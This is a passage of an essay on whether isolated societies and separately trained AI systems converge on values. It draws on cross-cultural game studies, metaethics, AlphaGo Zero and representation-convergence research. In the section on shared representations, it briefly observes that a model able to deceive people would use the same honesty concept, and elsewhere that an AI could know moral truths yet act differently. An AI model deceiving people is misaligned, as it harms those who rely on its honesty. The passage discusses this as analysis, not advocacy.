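The Machiguenga, whose families produce nearly everything for themselves, scored 1 for cooperation and 4.5 for market integration, so the formula predicts an average offer of 33.6%. The people of Lamalera, who hunt whales in large crews, scored 7 and 9, so it predicts 51.6%. The actual averages were 26% and 57%, so the formula correctly predicts that the Lamalera offer more but underestimates the difference. Cooperation and market integration together account for 47% of the variation between the societies' average offers.

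That figure is about averages, and individuals varied much more. A person's society accounted for only about 12% of the variation in individual offers, so most of the variation was within societies. The rankings were also rough, because the fieldworkers produced most of them by standing in a line and swapping places until each agreed with their neighbours about the order. The study also can't show whether trade made people fairer to strangers or whether fairness to strangers made trade easier.

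Differences in how researchers ran the game are unlikely to explain the results. Joseph Henrich used the same instructions with the Machiguenga, the Mapuche of Chile and students in Los Angeles, and recorded average offers of 26%, 34% and 48%. In one settlement in Ecuador, Achuar and Quichua people live together and often intermarry. The researcher there paired players at random, so proposers from both groups faced the same chance of refusal, yet the Achuar offered 43% on average and the Quichua 25%. Contact had not made the two groups alike, though the exact gap is uncertain because each group had about 15 proposers.

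A second round of the project, published in 2010, brought the total to 23 small-scale societies. This time the researchers measured market integration more objectively, as the share of its food that a household bought. Offers again rose with market integration, and on some measures they were also higher among followers of Islam or Christianity. If those religions taught people to be fair to strangers, part of the agreement about fairness in the modern world has a common cause.

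It is less clear what an offer reveals about someone's values, because two people can care equally about fairness and still disagree about whether a situation calls for it. The Orma of Kenya played a related game, in which players pay into a common fund. They immediately named it after the *harambee*, their local collection for roads and schools, and gave generously. Hunters in Lamalera, who divide every whale by strict rules, may have treated the money like a catch. Machiguenga farmers had no such custom and may have thought that nobody owes anything to an anonymous stranger.

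### How much intention matters

How people assign blame also varies across societies. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale Societies Exhibit Fundamental Variation in the Role of Intentions*, told short stories to people in eight small-scale societies, as well as in Los Angeles and rural Ukraine. In the stories, someone stole, injured another person, poisoned a water supply or broke a food taboo, either deliberately or by accident. Listeners judged how bad the act was and whether the person deserved punishment.

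People in Los Angeles and Ukraine judged deliberate acts much more harshly than accidents. Herders in Namibia and villagers on Yasawa, an island in Fiji, judged the two about equally harshly in most of the stories, and the other six societies fell in between. The societies also differed over excuses such as self-defence, insanity and necessity, but people in all ten gave some weight to intentions or circumstances (Medical Xpress, 2016). Barrett and colleagues suggest that the heavy emphasis on intention in industrial societies may be a fairly recent cultural product.

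The anthropologist Dan Sperber doubted that the answers were comparable. In *How not to combine ethnography and experiments* (2016), he observed that the Yasawans chose the middle of the five-point scale for nearly everything. They may have thought this was the proper way to answer, especially since some Pacific societies discourage speculation about other people's reasons. Clark Barrett replied that differences in interpretation could explain some or all of the variation, and that finding out would take much more work.

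Later evidence supports a real but smaller difference than the original ratings imply. In *Kinship intensity and the use of mental states in moral judgment*, Curtin, Barrett and colleagues describe a 2019 study in which Fijians again put more weight on outcomes than on intentions, but judged failed attempts to do harm somewhat bad. They also searched ethnographies and found that many societies held people liable for accidents. Among the Nivkh of eastern Siberia, for instance, a victim's clan had to take revenge on the killer or a male relative of the killer, even if the killing was accidental.

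Curtin and colleagues think that family structure explains much of the variation. Someone who can choose friends and business partners freely benefits from knowing whether a person meant to cause harm. Someone tied for life to a fixed circle of relatives has less use for knowing this, and a rule based only on the damage may settle quarrels faster. In the ten societies, people did pay less attention to intentions where kinship ties were tighter. But ten is a small number for testing the theory, and the theory came from the same ten societies.

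People who ignore intention when judging an act may still understand it. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, studied people in Madagascar who believe that incest brings disaster on a community even if the couple did not know they were related. They understood that the couple had meant no harm, but they treated blame and danger as separate matters and worried more about the danger. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* points out that people everywhere, including Westerners, judge some cases by actions and outcomes alone.

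### The same list with opposite verdicts

The two bodies of evidence are compatible. Societies largely agree on what counts for or against an act, such as loyalty to family, respect for property and whether the harm was deliberate. They differ in how much weight they give each consideration, whom it protects and which exceptions they allow. Studies that use broad labels like "property" probably exaggerate how alike societies are, and studies that use games or stories probably exaggerate the differences, because people in different societies can understand the same game or story differently.

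Commenting on the 60-society study, the philosopher David Wong contrasted Confucius with Xunzi, a later Confucian. Confucius held that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep. Xunzi held that a son should follow what is right rather than his father when the two conflict. Both thinkers valued family and justice, so people can disagree about which comes first even within one tradition.

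Such a disagreement can stay hidden. Imagine two societies that both disapprove of theft and of betraying one's father. Society A considers the betrayal as bad as the loss of two sheep, and society B as bad as the loss of five. If a father steals one sheep, his son keeps quiet in either society. If he steals ten, his son reports him in either society. If he steals three, his son reports him only in society A. Researchers who asked only about thefts of one sheep or ten would miss the difference.

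People can weigh the same values differently even when lives are at stake. Two other commentators, Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban, cite findings that people consider it wrong to sacrifice one person to save five. Yet *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports high acceptance of such sacrifices in a farming population in Nicaragua. Presumably both groups think killing is bad and saving lives is good.

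Isolated people often differ in what they require, permit and punish, but much less in what they treat as morally relevant. How compatible this makes their values depends on whom their rules protect. Two groups that share the rule of putting their own members first can go to war because of it, just as two agents who each want the most for themselves can come into conflict.

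## Why science seems to converge more than ethics

Isolated peoples calculated the same length for the lunar month and the same sums of squares, but they made different rules about killing. Philosophers who try to explain this contrast disagree mainly about whether there are moral truths to discover. *Moral realists* hold that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks or wants, so a society can be wrong about slavery just as it can be wrong about the moon. *Moral anti-realists* deny this. The contrast seems to support anti-realism, but realists have replies, and the way people usually compare science with ethics may exaggerate the contrast.

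### Mackie's argument from relativity

The philosopher J. L. Mackie gave the best-known anti-realist explanation in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977). Mackie's *argument from relativity* runs roughly as follows:

1. Moral codes vary widely between societies, periods and social classes.
2. Either this variation reflects different ways of life, or people are perceiving objective values and most of them perceive them badly.
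3. Ways of life explain the variation better.

Mackie argued from moral disagreement that there are probably no objective values to perceive. He granted that this disagreement proves nothing by itself, because it is only a fact of anthropology, so his argument depends on which of two explanations for it is better. He used monogamy as an example. Philosophy Level's *Mackie’s Argument from Relativity* gives his explanation as "people approve of monogamy because they participate in a monogamous way of life", and not mainly the other way round. A realist has to suppose instead that some societies can see the value of monogamy and others somehow can't. Mackie thought scientific disputes come from guesses that go beyond the evidence, and he found it hard to explain a dispute about monogamy that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mackie's Arguments for the Moral Error Theory* adds that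 moral disagreements are often unusually hard to settle.

A realist can object to the second step on the grounds that the objective values may be a few general principles, which lead to different rules in different circumstances. A duty to provide for widows might require a man to marry his dead brother's wife in one society and to pay taxes for pensions in another. Mackie anticipated this objection and replied that people seldom reach moral judgments by applying principles. In his view, they respond immediately to something about an act, and people elsewhere respond differently to the same act. The studies of moral rules across societies give the realist some support, since people largely agreed on what counts for or against an act. But circumstances don't obviously explain why the Achuar and Quichua players who lived in the same settlement divided money so differently.

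The third step also has a gap, because a way of life can lead people to true beliefs. Maya scribes tracked Venus because their religion made it important, but their figure for its cycle was nearly right because of how Venus actually moves. Mackie needs ways of life to explain people's moral answers as well as their questions, leaving nothing for moral facts to explain. That is plausible for monogamy but less obvious for the Moriori, whose tradition says that a ban on killing came before their peaceful way of life. Mackie could still reply that people tired of fighting didn't need to perceive a moral fact to ban killing.

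### Williams on how to explain agreement

Mackie's argument relies on moral disagreement, but the British philosopher Bernard Williams gave one in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) that would still apply if everyone came to agree. Williams thought that agreement needs explaining as much as disagreement does, and the right explanation depends on the subject. In science, investigators should ideally converge, and the best explanation of their convergence would include that "the answer represents how things are". Williams saw no coherent hope of this in ethics, at least for very general claims. People might still come to agree about ethics, but something other than moral facts would have to explain it, such as shared needs or a shared upbringing.

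Williams's contrast rests on the claim that how things are can explain convergence in science but not in ethics. To support the claim about science, he described an *absolute conception* of the world, a description that depends as little as possible on any particular kind of observer, so that investigators very different from us could arrive at it. Mass and distance belong in it, but Williams thought that colour does not, because creatures with other eyes might not sort things into green and not green. People still know that grass is green, but they know it from a human point of view.

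The philosopher Hilary Putnam illustrates the idea with an example from optics in *Bernard Williams and the Absolute Conception of the World*, a lecture in the Gifford Archives. Elmer stands on a hill and Ermintrude stands far below, so each looks tiny to the other. Their heights, the distance between them and the laws of optics explain both views, and both people can accept that explanation. Williams hoped that the absolute conception would similarly explain every limited view of the world, as well as how anyone could have reached the absolute conception itself.

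Ethical language doesn't fit into such a description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006) discusses his interest in *thick concepts*, such as cowardice, brutality and gratitude, which both describe an act and guide people's response to it. People in a society that uses the word "chaste" can know that someone is chaste, but outsiders who don't share the concern behind the word can't use it as their own. The word depends on the interests of one community, whereas colour words depend on eyes that nearly all humans have. Williams thought that people who notice this dependence on their community's interests may lose confidence in the word, so reflection can destroy ethical knowledge as well as produce it. He also doubted that facts about human nature would support a single form of ethical life for everyone.

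### Putnam's objections

Putnam rejected the idea that colour is only a human point of view. He argued that being green is a fact about a surface: roughly, that it reflects little red light compared with light of other colours. The boundaries of "green" are vague, but units of time are also imprecise, and events still take time. Williams could accept all this and keep most of his position, because moving colour into the absolute conception would still leave values outside it. Putnam agrees that valuing things does not come from an organ like the eye.

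A deeper difficulty is that physics can't establish that an astronomer's marks on paper are about Venus, even though it can predict which marks the astronomer will make. Nor can it define supply and demand. A conception built only from physics therefore can't explain how anyone describes the world, or what it means for two species to agree about it. Williams partly admitted this, writing that the absolute conception would help to explain such things "to us, though not necessarily to those alien investigators". Putnam concluded that the absolute conception is then just one more local view.

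This defeats the ambitious version of the idea, but a weaker version can still support the contrast between science and ethics. We can explain why astronomers in Copán and Babylon both found a month of about 29.53 days by referring to the moon and to people who counted days, without reducing their beliefs to physics. Williams needs only the claim that when societies agree about murder, no moral fact explains their agreement in the way the moon explains the astronomers' agreement.

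Putnam also argued that facts and values are too entangled to treat so differently, using Aztec sacrifice as an example. On Williams's view, we can say that the Aztecs were wrong to believe that gods would be angry without sacrifices, but not that their way of life was wrong, because it is too distant to be a real option for us. Putnam replied that the belief and the practice depended on each other, so it is odd to judge only one of them. He also found it contradictory for Williams to say that distant peoples have ethical knowledge, which implies that some of their ethical beliefs are true, but that we cannot ask whether those beliefs are true.

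Putnam is probably right that distance doesn't prevent us from condemning the sacrifices. But our moral judgment about them has different support from our factual one. If the gods did not exist, the killings did not feed them. No discovery about gods or the sun, however, would settle whether it would have been wrong to kill captives if the gods had existed.

### Correcting for error and self-interest

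Realists reject Williams's second premise. They think moral truths could lead people to agree, but that ignorance, self-interest and poor reasoning get in the way. Richard Boyd wrote in 1988 that "agreement on nonmoral issues would eliminate almost all disagreement" about ordinary moral questions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* reports. David Brink added failures of rationality as a cause of disagreement. Derek Parfit argued in *On What Matters* (2011) that people would have similar moral beliefs if they knew the relevant facts, understood the arguments and were free from distorting influences. He accepted that deep disagreement in those conditions would be a serious problem for his view. In an earlier book, he had pointed out that many people had studied non-religious ethics systematically only since about 1960, so the subject might still be young.

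Some of the historical cases fit these replies. The Mexica falsely believed that the sun needed human sacrifices, and slave owners had a financial interest in defending slavery. Critics of realism therefore look for disagreements that would remain after correcting for false beliefs and self-interest.

The philosopher Richard Brandt looked among the Hopi for a moral disagreement that didn't rest on different factual beliefs. Hopi children caught birds, tied them to strings and played with them so roughly that the birds usually died. An informant told Brandt that nobody objected. The Hopi believed neither that birds felt no pain nor that they were rewarded after death. According to John Doris and Stephen Stich in *As a Matter of Fact*, the Hopi apparently considered animals closer to humans than the average white American did. Brandt concluded that the two groups had a "basic difference of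 attitude". Michele Moody-Adams objected that an act takes its meaning from its culture, so an outsider can't be sure that both groups are judging the same thing. She may be right, but the same doubt would apply to evidence that cultures agree.

In *How to Argue about Disagreement* (2008), Doris and Alexandra Plakias chose a case within one country. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen had argued that white southerners in the United States belong to a *culture of honour*, in which a man must answer an insult or appear weak. Such cultures tend to develop among herders in places with no police, because their animals are easy to steal. Herders from remote parts of Britain settled much of the South, and these attitudes outlasted the herding.

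Nisbett and Cohen tested this with letters to employers from an invented job applicant with a criminal record. In one version, he had killed a man who had boasted of sleeping with his fiancée and challenged him to a fight. In the other, he had stolen cars when his family needed money. Among the 112 replies, southern employers were more sympathetic to the killer than northern ones, but not to the thief. In another experiment, a stranger bumped into male students in a corridor and swore at them. Cortisol, a stress hormone, rose by about 85% in southerners and 35% in northerners. Among students who weren't insulted, it rose by about 40% in both groups.

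Doris and his colleagues then considered each of the realist's corrections. Northerners and southerners would agree on the facts, including that the man was insulted. Self-interest is a poor explanation, because an employer gains nothing by excusing a stranger, and southerners would presumably allow other men to defend their honour too. There is no evidence that southerners reason worse. If these corrections would not produce agreement between two groups that share a language, a government and much of their history, they seem less likely to do so between peoples who have never met.

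This argument is weaker than it appears, because nobody gave the southerners full information and plenty of time to reflect. The researchers only imagined the result. Hormones measure stress, and the letters measured sympathy, but neither is a considered moral judgment. Ben Fraser and Marc Hauser object that the groups differ only in how strongly they disapprove of violence after an insult. That is still a real difference, because it can change a decision when values conflict. Fraser and Hauser prefer a study of Maya villagers in Mexico, who judged harm from failing to act to be just as bad as harm from acting. Maya people in a nearby town judged acting to be substantially worse.

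Doris and Plakias also discussed a case in which officials could prevent a deadly riot by convicting an innocent man. Chinese participants condemned the officials less than Americans did. Robson (2022) replies that answers to this case show partiality and other defects that ideal judges would lack. Fitzpatrick, in *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology*, appeals to how people acquire norms and form everyday judgments. Such replies need evidence of a defect besides the disputed verdict itself. Otherwise, each side can accuse the other of bias simply for disagreeing.

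Some realists accept that honour cultures differ deeply from liberal ones. *What Should Realists Say About Honor Cultures?* interprets honour as a set of rules for competing over prestige and argues that its principles remain morally plausible in some contexts. On this view, there may be more than one sound set of values. This kind of realism avoids Doris and Plakias's argument, but it gives no reason to expect independent minds to choose the same set.

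### The spread of liberal values

In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, the philosopher Michael Huemer (2016) thinks that realists can point to moral agreement that anti-realists struggle to explain. He defines liberalism broadly, as the view that people are moral equals, deserve respect and should not suffer needless violence or coercion. Values have moved toward liberalism for centuries. Europe's murder rate has fallen from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today, partly because attitudes to killing have changed. Slavery was once legal in many societies and is now illegal in every country. Huemer argues that genes change too slowly to explain this trend, and that culture alone does not explain why so many changes went in the same direction. He concludes that the best explanation is that people gradually discovered that liberal values are correct, using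 the same kind of insight that gives them knowledge of mathematics.

The trend is less regular than he suggests. The Overcoming Bias post *Testing Moral Progress* quotes his remark that it is hard to think of an issue on which attitudes moved the other way. But after slavery had largely died out in north-western Europe by the end of the Middle Ages, Europeans built an enormous slave system in the Americas.

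The countries that abolished slavery also influenced one another. Huemer gives abolition dates for 49 countries. If their decisions had an average correlation of 0.5, an invented but modest figure, they would amount to about two independent cases (49 / (1 + 48 × 0.5)). Isolated societies that became liberal separately would be much better evidence. Rome and Qin separately passed laws against human sacrifice, but both kept slavery.

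Huemer's figures show what people came to reject but not why, and other causes could also have produced the trend. People who gain from equal rights usually outnumber those who lose from them, and richer states are better at suppressing violence. Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, argues that anti-realism fits the historical record better than Huemer's realism does. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* argues more generally that people's moral views may converge for reasons unrelated to truth, so realists must show that the convergence happened for the right reasons.

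### Street's argument from evolution

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), the philosopher Sharon Street argues that even the most widespread moral attitudes have a cause that has nothing to do with moral truth. In nearly every culture, people judge that we have greater obligations to our own children than to strangers, and that someone's kindness is a reason to be kind in return. People don't hold the opposite views, that we owe more to strangers than to our children or that kindness is a reason to harm the person who showed it. Street explains this by natural selection, since creatures with those attitudes would leave few descendants.

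Selection probably acted on older tendencies rather than on the judgments themselves. These tendencies include a bird's urge to feed its chicks and a chimpanzee's readiness to help another that has groomed it. Street admits that the details are speculative and that culture and reasoning also affect what people value. She argues that realists must say how evolution is related to the moral truth, and that both possible answers are bad.

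If evolution shaped our values without any relation to moral truth, they could match it only by luck. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. If there is a relation, it is presumably that recognising moral truths helped our ancestors survive. Street considers this poor science. Parents who care for their children have more surviving descendants whether or not caring for children is objectively good, so the moral truth adds nothing to the explanation. Eyesight is different, because an ancestor who saw a leopard in time escaped partly because there really was a leopard.

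A realist may answer that reasoning has since corrected the moral beliefs evolution gave us, much as physicists corrected our inherited ideas about motion. Street replies that people can only test their moral beliefs against other moral beliefs, which evolution also shaped. Physicists could test their ideas about motion by watching how objects fall. Huemer would add that evolution favours concern for relatives, but people have come to care about strangers too, so something other than evolution must explain the change. That could be moral insight, or it could be trade, which made strangers more useful.

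If Street is right, people almost everywhere approve of helping family and returning favours because all humans inherited these tendencies from the same ancestors. Their agreement is therefore not evidence that separate societies discovered the same truths. This is Galton's problem again, with the whole species as the related group.

### Is the comparison fair?

Lecture notes in Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019) give the usual version of the contrast, which they describe as crude, that all cultures agree on physics and mathematics but still disagree about ethics. Isolated peoples did not agree on physics. Greek writers explained the world with four elements, Chinese writers with five phases, and the Mexica thought the sun needed blood. These peoples did agree on things anyone could count, such as the days in a month. Physicists now agree on far more, but they belong to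 one connected community and learn from much the same textbooks. The first premise of the argument about AI therefore holds for arithmetic and simple observation, but the history of isolated societies gives little support for extending it to scientific theories.

Mathematicians do not agree on everything either. Justin Clarke-Doane argues in *Morality and Mathematics* (2020) that they disagree about axioms, the assumptions from which they prove everything else, and that some of these disputes look no easier to resolve than moral ones. One dispute concerns the rule that every statement is either true or false. Suppose we ask whether an irrational number (one that is not a ratio of whole numbers) raised to an irrational power can ever give a rational result. Take √2^√2. If it is rational, the answer is yes. If it is irrational, raise it to the power √2 again:

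(√2^√2)^√2 = √2^(√2 × √2) = √2² = 2

The result is rational, so the answer is yes in either case. Most mathematicians accept this proof, but *intuitionists* do not, because it doesn't establish which case holds and so doesn't produce an example. They accept the conclusion only because other proofs give an example.

Another dispute is about the *continuum hypothesis*, which states that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of points on a line. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the standard axioms, if consistent, can neither prove nor disprove it. Mathematicians would need a new axiom to settle it, and they have not agreed on one.

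Clarke-Doane concludes that if disagreement about basic principles counts against moral facts, it counts against mathematical facts too. A fair comparison would compare axioms with moral principles, and theorems with the verdicts that follow from those principles. Utilitarians, who think that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing, largely agree about what their principle implies once they agree on the facts. Some of the agreement in mathematics is also about which theorems follow from which axioms. But intuitionists and their opponents calculate the same Bernoulli numbers, so disputes about axioms don't affect the results that Seki and Bernoulli shared, whereas disputes about moral principles quickly lead to disagreement about practical questions.

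Mathematicians can also settle some disputes by accepting both theories, an option that isn't available in ethics. The angles of a triangle on a flat surface add up to 180 degrees. On a globe, a triangle that runs from the North Pole to the equator, a quarter of the way around the equator and back to the pole has three right angles, which add up to 270 degrees. Mathematicians don't have to choose between the two geometries, because each describes a different surface. Some mathematicians treat rival axioms for sets in the same way. Clarke-Doane argues that accepting rival moral systems wouldn't settle what to do. If one system requires a son to report his father and another requires him to keep quiet, he still has to do one or the other, even if both systems are somehow correct.

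Feedback explains part of the difference between science and ethics. *Rational subjects and rational practitioners* suggests that controversy grows with a subject's distance from conclusive experiments, so there is little in physics, more in history and a great deal in morality. This helps the moral realist, because people can disagree indefinitely about a question that has a true answer if nobody can find it, such as what a Maya king ate on a particular morning. But a moral truth that nobody can check would give no reason to expect isolated minds to converge.

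People also tend to compare settled science with contested ethics, although each subject has both kinds of question.

| Subject | Settled | Contested |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | The first four squares add up to 30 | Whether to adopt an axiom that decides the continuum hypothesis |
| Science | The lunar month averages 29.53 days | Whether particles have definite positions before measurement |
| Ethics | Parents should look after their children | Whether a son should report his father for theft |

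The contrast between science and ethics shrinks when we compare questions in the same column, but it does not disappear. Two Maya cities and the Babylonians agreed on the length of the lunar month to within a minute, whereas hardly anyone could say exactly how much a parent should sacrifice for a child. Most settled ethical claims are vague, and people disagree when they have to make them precise.

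### Predictions for minds that are not human

Mackie's explanation predicts that a mind with no body or children, which could copy itself at will, would have different values from ours because it would live differently. It also allows two such minds to have similar values without any contact if they lived in similar ways. AI systems that different companies built for the same kind of work might therefore develop values closer to one another's than to ours, even if there were no moral truths.

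Street argues that values depend on what natural selection favoured. If humans had evolved more like lions, whose males often kill cubs they did not father, Street suggests that men might have felt that killing another man's children was right. AI systems do not evolve by natural selection, but training also strengthens some tendencies and weakens others. By the same reasoning, an AI system's values would reflect what its training rewarded, and systems trained with different rewards would tend to have different values.

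Williams would expect capable minds of any kind to be able to agree with us about physics. He gives no reason to expect agreement about ethics, and if we found it, he would look for a cause other than moral facts. Putnam would expect a less sharp division between physics and ethics, because minds with other interests might describe even the physical world in terms we don't use, and their descriptions could be as true as ours.

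Realists predict convergence most strongly. If Parfit is right, well-informed, impartial and reflective minds should largely agree about ethics, provided they have the concepts and can understand the arguments. If Huemer is right that moral and mathematical knowledge come from the same capacity, a mind that is excellent at mathematics has at least part of what it needs to be good at ethics. Boyd's realism implies a more limited convergence, because it ties moral goodness to satisfying human needs. Just as an alien could learn how we digest food, it could learn what is good for humans without wanting to promote it.

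Studies of brain damage suggest that people can know what is right without caring about it. *As a Matter of Fact* describes patients with injuries to the ventromedial cortex, a region at the front of the brain. They do well on intelligence tests and give ordinary answers to hypothetical moral questions, but many make disastrous decisions and behave badly towards others. The philosopher Adina Roskies argues that they make genuine moral judgments without the usual motivation to act on them. Michael Smith holds that a judgment without any such motivation is not really a moral judgment, unless the person is weak-willed or otherwise impaired. If Roskies is right, an AI system could agree with us about every moral truth and still make very different choices.

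## Solutions and conventions found by separately trained AI systems

Researchers can train the same AI network twice from scratch, or start many groups of identical agents and keep them apart, to see whether the results match. They can't do this with human societies, for example by resettling the Chatham Islands to see whether another group of Polynesians would also ban killing. In AI experiments like these, a program that had never seen a game played by humans found moves that people already knew, while separate groups of identical agents adopted different conventions.

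### Learning Go from the rules alone

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones, each trying to control more of the board. Over centuries, strong players worked out *joseki*, standard sequences of corner moves that give both sides a fair result. In 2017 the AI company DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a program that was given the rules but no human games.

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, explain how it learned. A neural network looks at a position and gives each possible move a probability p. It also gives an estimate v of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations of how play might continue. This search produces its own probabilities π, which usually favour better moves than the network's first guess. After the game, training adjusts the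 network to reduce

(z − v)² − (π₁ log p₁ + π₂ log p₂ + …)

plus a small penalty on large network weights. Here z is the actual result, +1 or −1. If the network rated a position at 0.6 and the player went on to lose, the first term is (−1 − 0.6)² = 2.56. A rating of −0.6 would have cost only 0.16. The second part is smallest when the network's probabilities match those of the search. The improved network then plays the next games against itself.

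AlphaGo Zero began with random moves, and after three hours it was playing like a human beginner, greedily capturing stones. Over three days and 4.9 million games, it found several joseki (standard corner sequences) that professionals use. It then won 100 games to 0 against the program that had defeated Lee Sedol. DeepMind (2017) described this as accumulating thousands of years of human knowledge in a few days.

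AlphaGo Zero did not keep playing every human sequence it had rediscovered. After 47 hours of training, the corner sequence it played most often was one that professionals often use, but it later switched to a variation that nobody had known. It also learned to handle ladders, in which one player chases the other's stones diagonally across the board, only late in training, although human beginners learn about them early. Silver and colleagues trained a second network to imitate strong human players. That network predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training.

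AlphaGo Zero trained without any human games, so it could not have copied the joseki (standard corner sequences) it shares with human players. People designed its network, but it is hard to see how a general design for reading a board could contain particular corner sequences. AlphaGo Zero is therefore a better case of independent rediscovery than most pairs of modern scientists who reach the same result.

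*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) found similar evidence about concepts in a related program that had taught itself chess. The researchers used simple formulas to predict human concepts, such as a threat of checkmate, from activity inside the network. Partway through training, the formulas could account for more than 75% of the variation in the score that Stockfish, a conventional chess program, gives to a position. A second training run produced similar results. But the formulas often failed for concepts about pawns, and a successful prediction may rely on something that is only correlated with the human concept.

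### Why a clear winner produces agreement

A much smaller game helps explain the rediscoveries. Two players take turns removing one, two or three matches from a pile of 21, and whoever takes the last match wins. The first player can always win by taking one match, which leaves 20, and then leaving a multiple of four after each turn. If the opponent takes k matches, the first player takes 4 − k, so the pile shrinks to 16, 12, 8, 4 and 0. Any other first move lets the opponent use the same method. Learners that play enough games against improving opponents should therefore find the same first move, whoever built them. But a player facing 20 matches will lose to good play whatever it does, so separate learners may form different habits there.

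Go is far too large to solve this way, but its rules also determine who wins each game. A weak corner sequence starts to lose games once an opponent finds the right reply, and in self-play the opponent improves as fast as the learner. Seki and Bernoulli could check their formulas by adding up a few squares, and AlphaGo Zero could learn from the results of millions of games.

The designers also gave AlphaGo Zero its goal. If they had swapped the rewards for winning and losing, the same method would have trained it to lose. So the program and human professionals converged on the means of winning. Their shared goal of winning came from the definition of the game, so it is not evidence of which goals a learner would adopt if nobody supplied one.

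Even when a problem has a definite right answer, learners can describe it in different ways. Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025), in *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, trained many copies of a network on standard problems about moving objects. Physicists have two equivalent ways to treat these problems. The Lagrangian uses positions and velocities, while the Hamiltonian uses positions and momenta. The networks usually settled on one or the other. They tended to converge when the problems were more varied, and only the Lagrangian description carried over to non-standard problems. But the networks' design drew on both formulations, so the experiment doesn't show that a more general learner would have found either.

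### Do networks come to represent the world alike?

Most AI systems learn from text and pictures, where there is no winner. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that these systems are converging too. A network turns each input into a *representation*, a list of numbers, and gives similar lists to inputs it treats as alike. Two networks may use different numbers, so the researchers compared which inputs each network places close together. Suppose one network's three nearest neighbours for a photo of a dog are a wolf, a fox and a cat, and another's are a wolf, a cat and a horse. They share two of the three, which gives a score of 0.67. The average score over many photos measures how similar the two networks' representations are.

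Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that could do more tasks represented images in more similar ways. They then gave language models the captions of Wikipedia pictures and gave vision models the pictures. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more often the captions it represented as similar belonged to pictures that the vision models also represented as similar.

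The best match scored only 0.16 out of 1, and the researchers left open whether that is high. With 1,024 pictures and ten neighbours for each, two unrelated networks would score about 10/1,023, or 0.01, by chance. A score of 0.16 means the models shared one or two neighbours in ten on average, which is far more than chance but far from full agreement.

The proposed cause resembles the pressure in Go. Every task rules out some ways of representing the world, so a network that must do many tasks has few left. Larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and training tends to favour simple solutions. Huh and colleagues think the remaining representation is a statistical model of the reality behind both words and pictures. They named the hypothesis after Plato, who thought that we perceive only shadows of reality. In their clearest example, one model learns which colour words occur together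 in text, and another learns which colours occur together in photographs. The two models arrange the colours in much the same way, and both arrangements resemble human perception.

The main challenge came from Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They showed that on some measures, networks with longer lists of numbers look more alike even if they have nothing in common. Researchers also usually report the best match between any layer of one network and any layer of the other, and larger networks have more layers to try. To correct for both problems, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their pictures, and calculated the similarity again many times. If s is the real score and τ is a level that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, the corrected score is

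(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if s is below τ. A score of 0.5 shrinks to about 0.17 if shuffled captions often reach 0.4.

After this correction, the correlation between a common measure of overall similarity and the language models' performance fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that as networks improve, they become more alike in which things they place close together, but not in how far apart they place them. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that correcting the best match over all layers can remove the signal of overall similarity, so it is still unclear whether overall similarity also increases with ability. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the two kinds of measure compare different things, so a contrast between them is hard to interpret.

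Shared design can also make networks look alike. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that training made language models less alike. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the untrained models scored 0.864 and the trained ones 0.612. Untrained networks have learned nothing about the world, so their similarity must come from how people build them. The models also differed more in how they reasoned than in how they represented their inputs. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that developers often aim for human-like systems and build them for the same hardware.

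*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds a philosophical objection, that matching patterns do not establish what the patterns represent. Two networks could share a pattern that responds to dogs whether it represents dogs or anything that looks like a dog in poor light. The evidence that withstands these objections is the overlap in which items vision and language models represent as similar. Sighted people wrote the captions, so the two kinds of model have a common source, but that source is partly the world itself, as the hypothesis requires.

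### Shared representations and shared goals

Two systems could agree completely about the world and still have different goals. AlphaGo Zero used one network to play both Black and White, so both sides had the same representation of the board, but each could win only if the other lost. The argument about tasks applies to goals only if the tasks reward the same goals. It also works best for things that appear in many kinds of data. Huh and colleagues ask how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", and most values are similarly hard to show in a picture.

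Shared representations could still contribute to shared values indirectly. If models trained on human writing all form much the same concept of honesty, two developers who reward honesty will be rewarding nearly the same thing. But a model also needs that concept to deceive people well, so having it makes honesty easier to teach but doesn't make the model likely to be honest.

### A game with two equally good answers

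In other situations there is no best answer to find. Suppose two agents must each say Q or M without consulting each other. Both get 100 points if they say the same name, and both lose 50 if they don't. If a share p of an agent's possible partners say Q, its average score is

- for saying Q: 100p − 50(1 − p) = 150p − 50
- for saying M: 100(1 − p) − 50p = 100 − 150p

Saying Q is better whenever p is more than one half. Once everyone says Q, or everyone says M, an agent that switches alone gets −50 instead of 100. Each outcome is an *equilibrium*, meaning that no agent can gain by changing alone, and the two are equally good.

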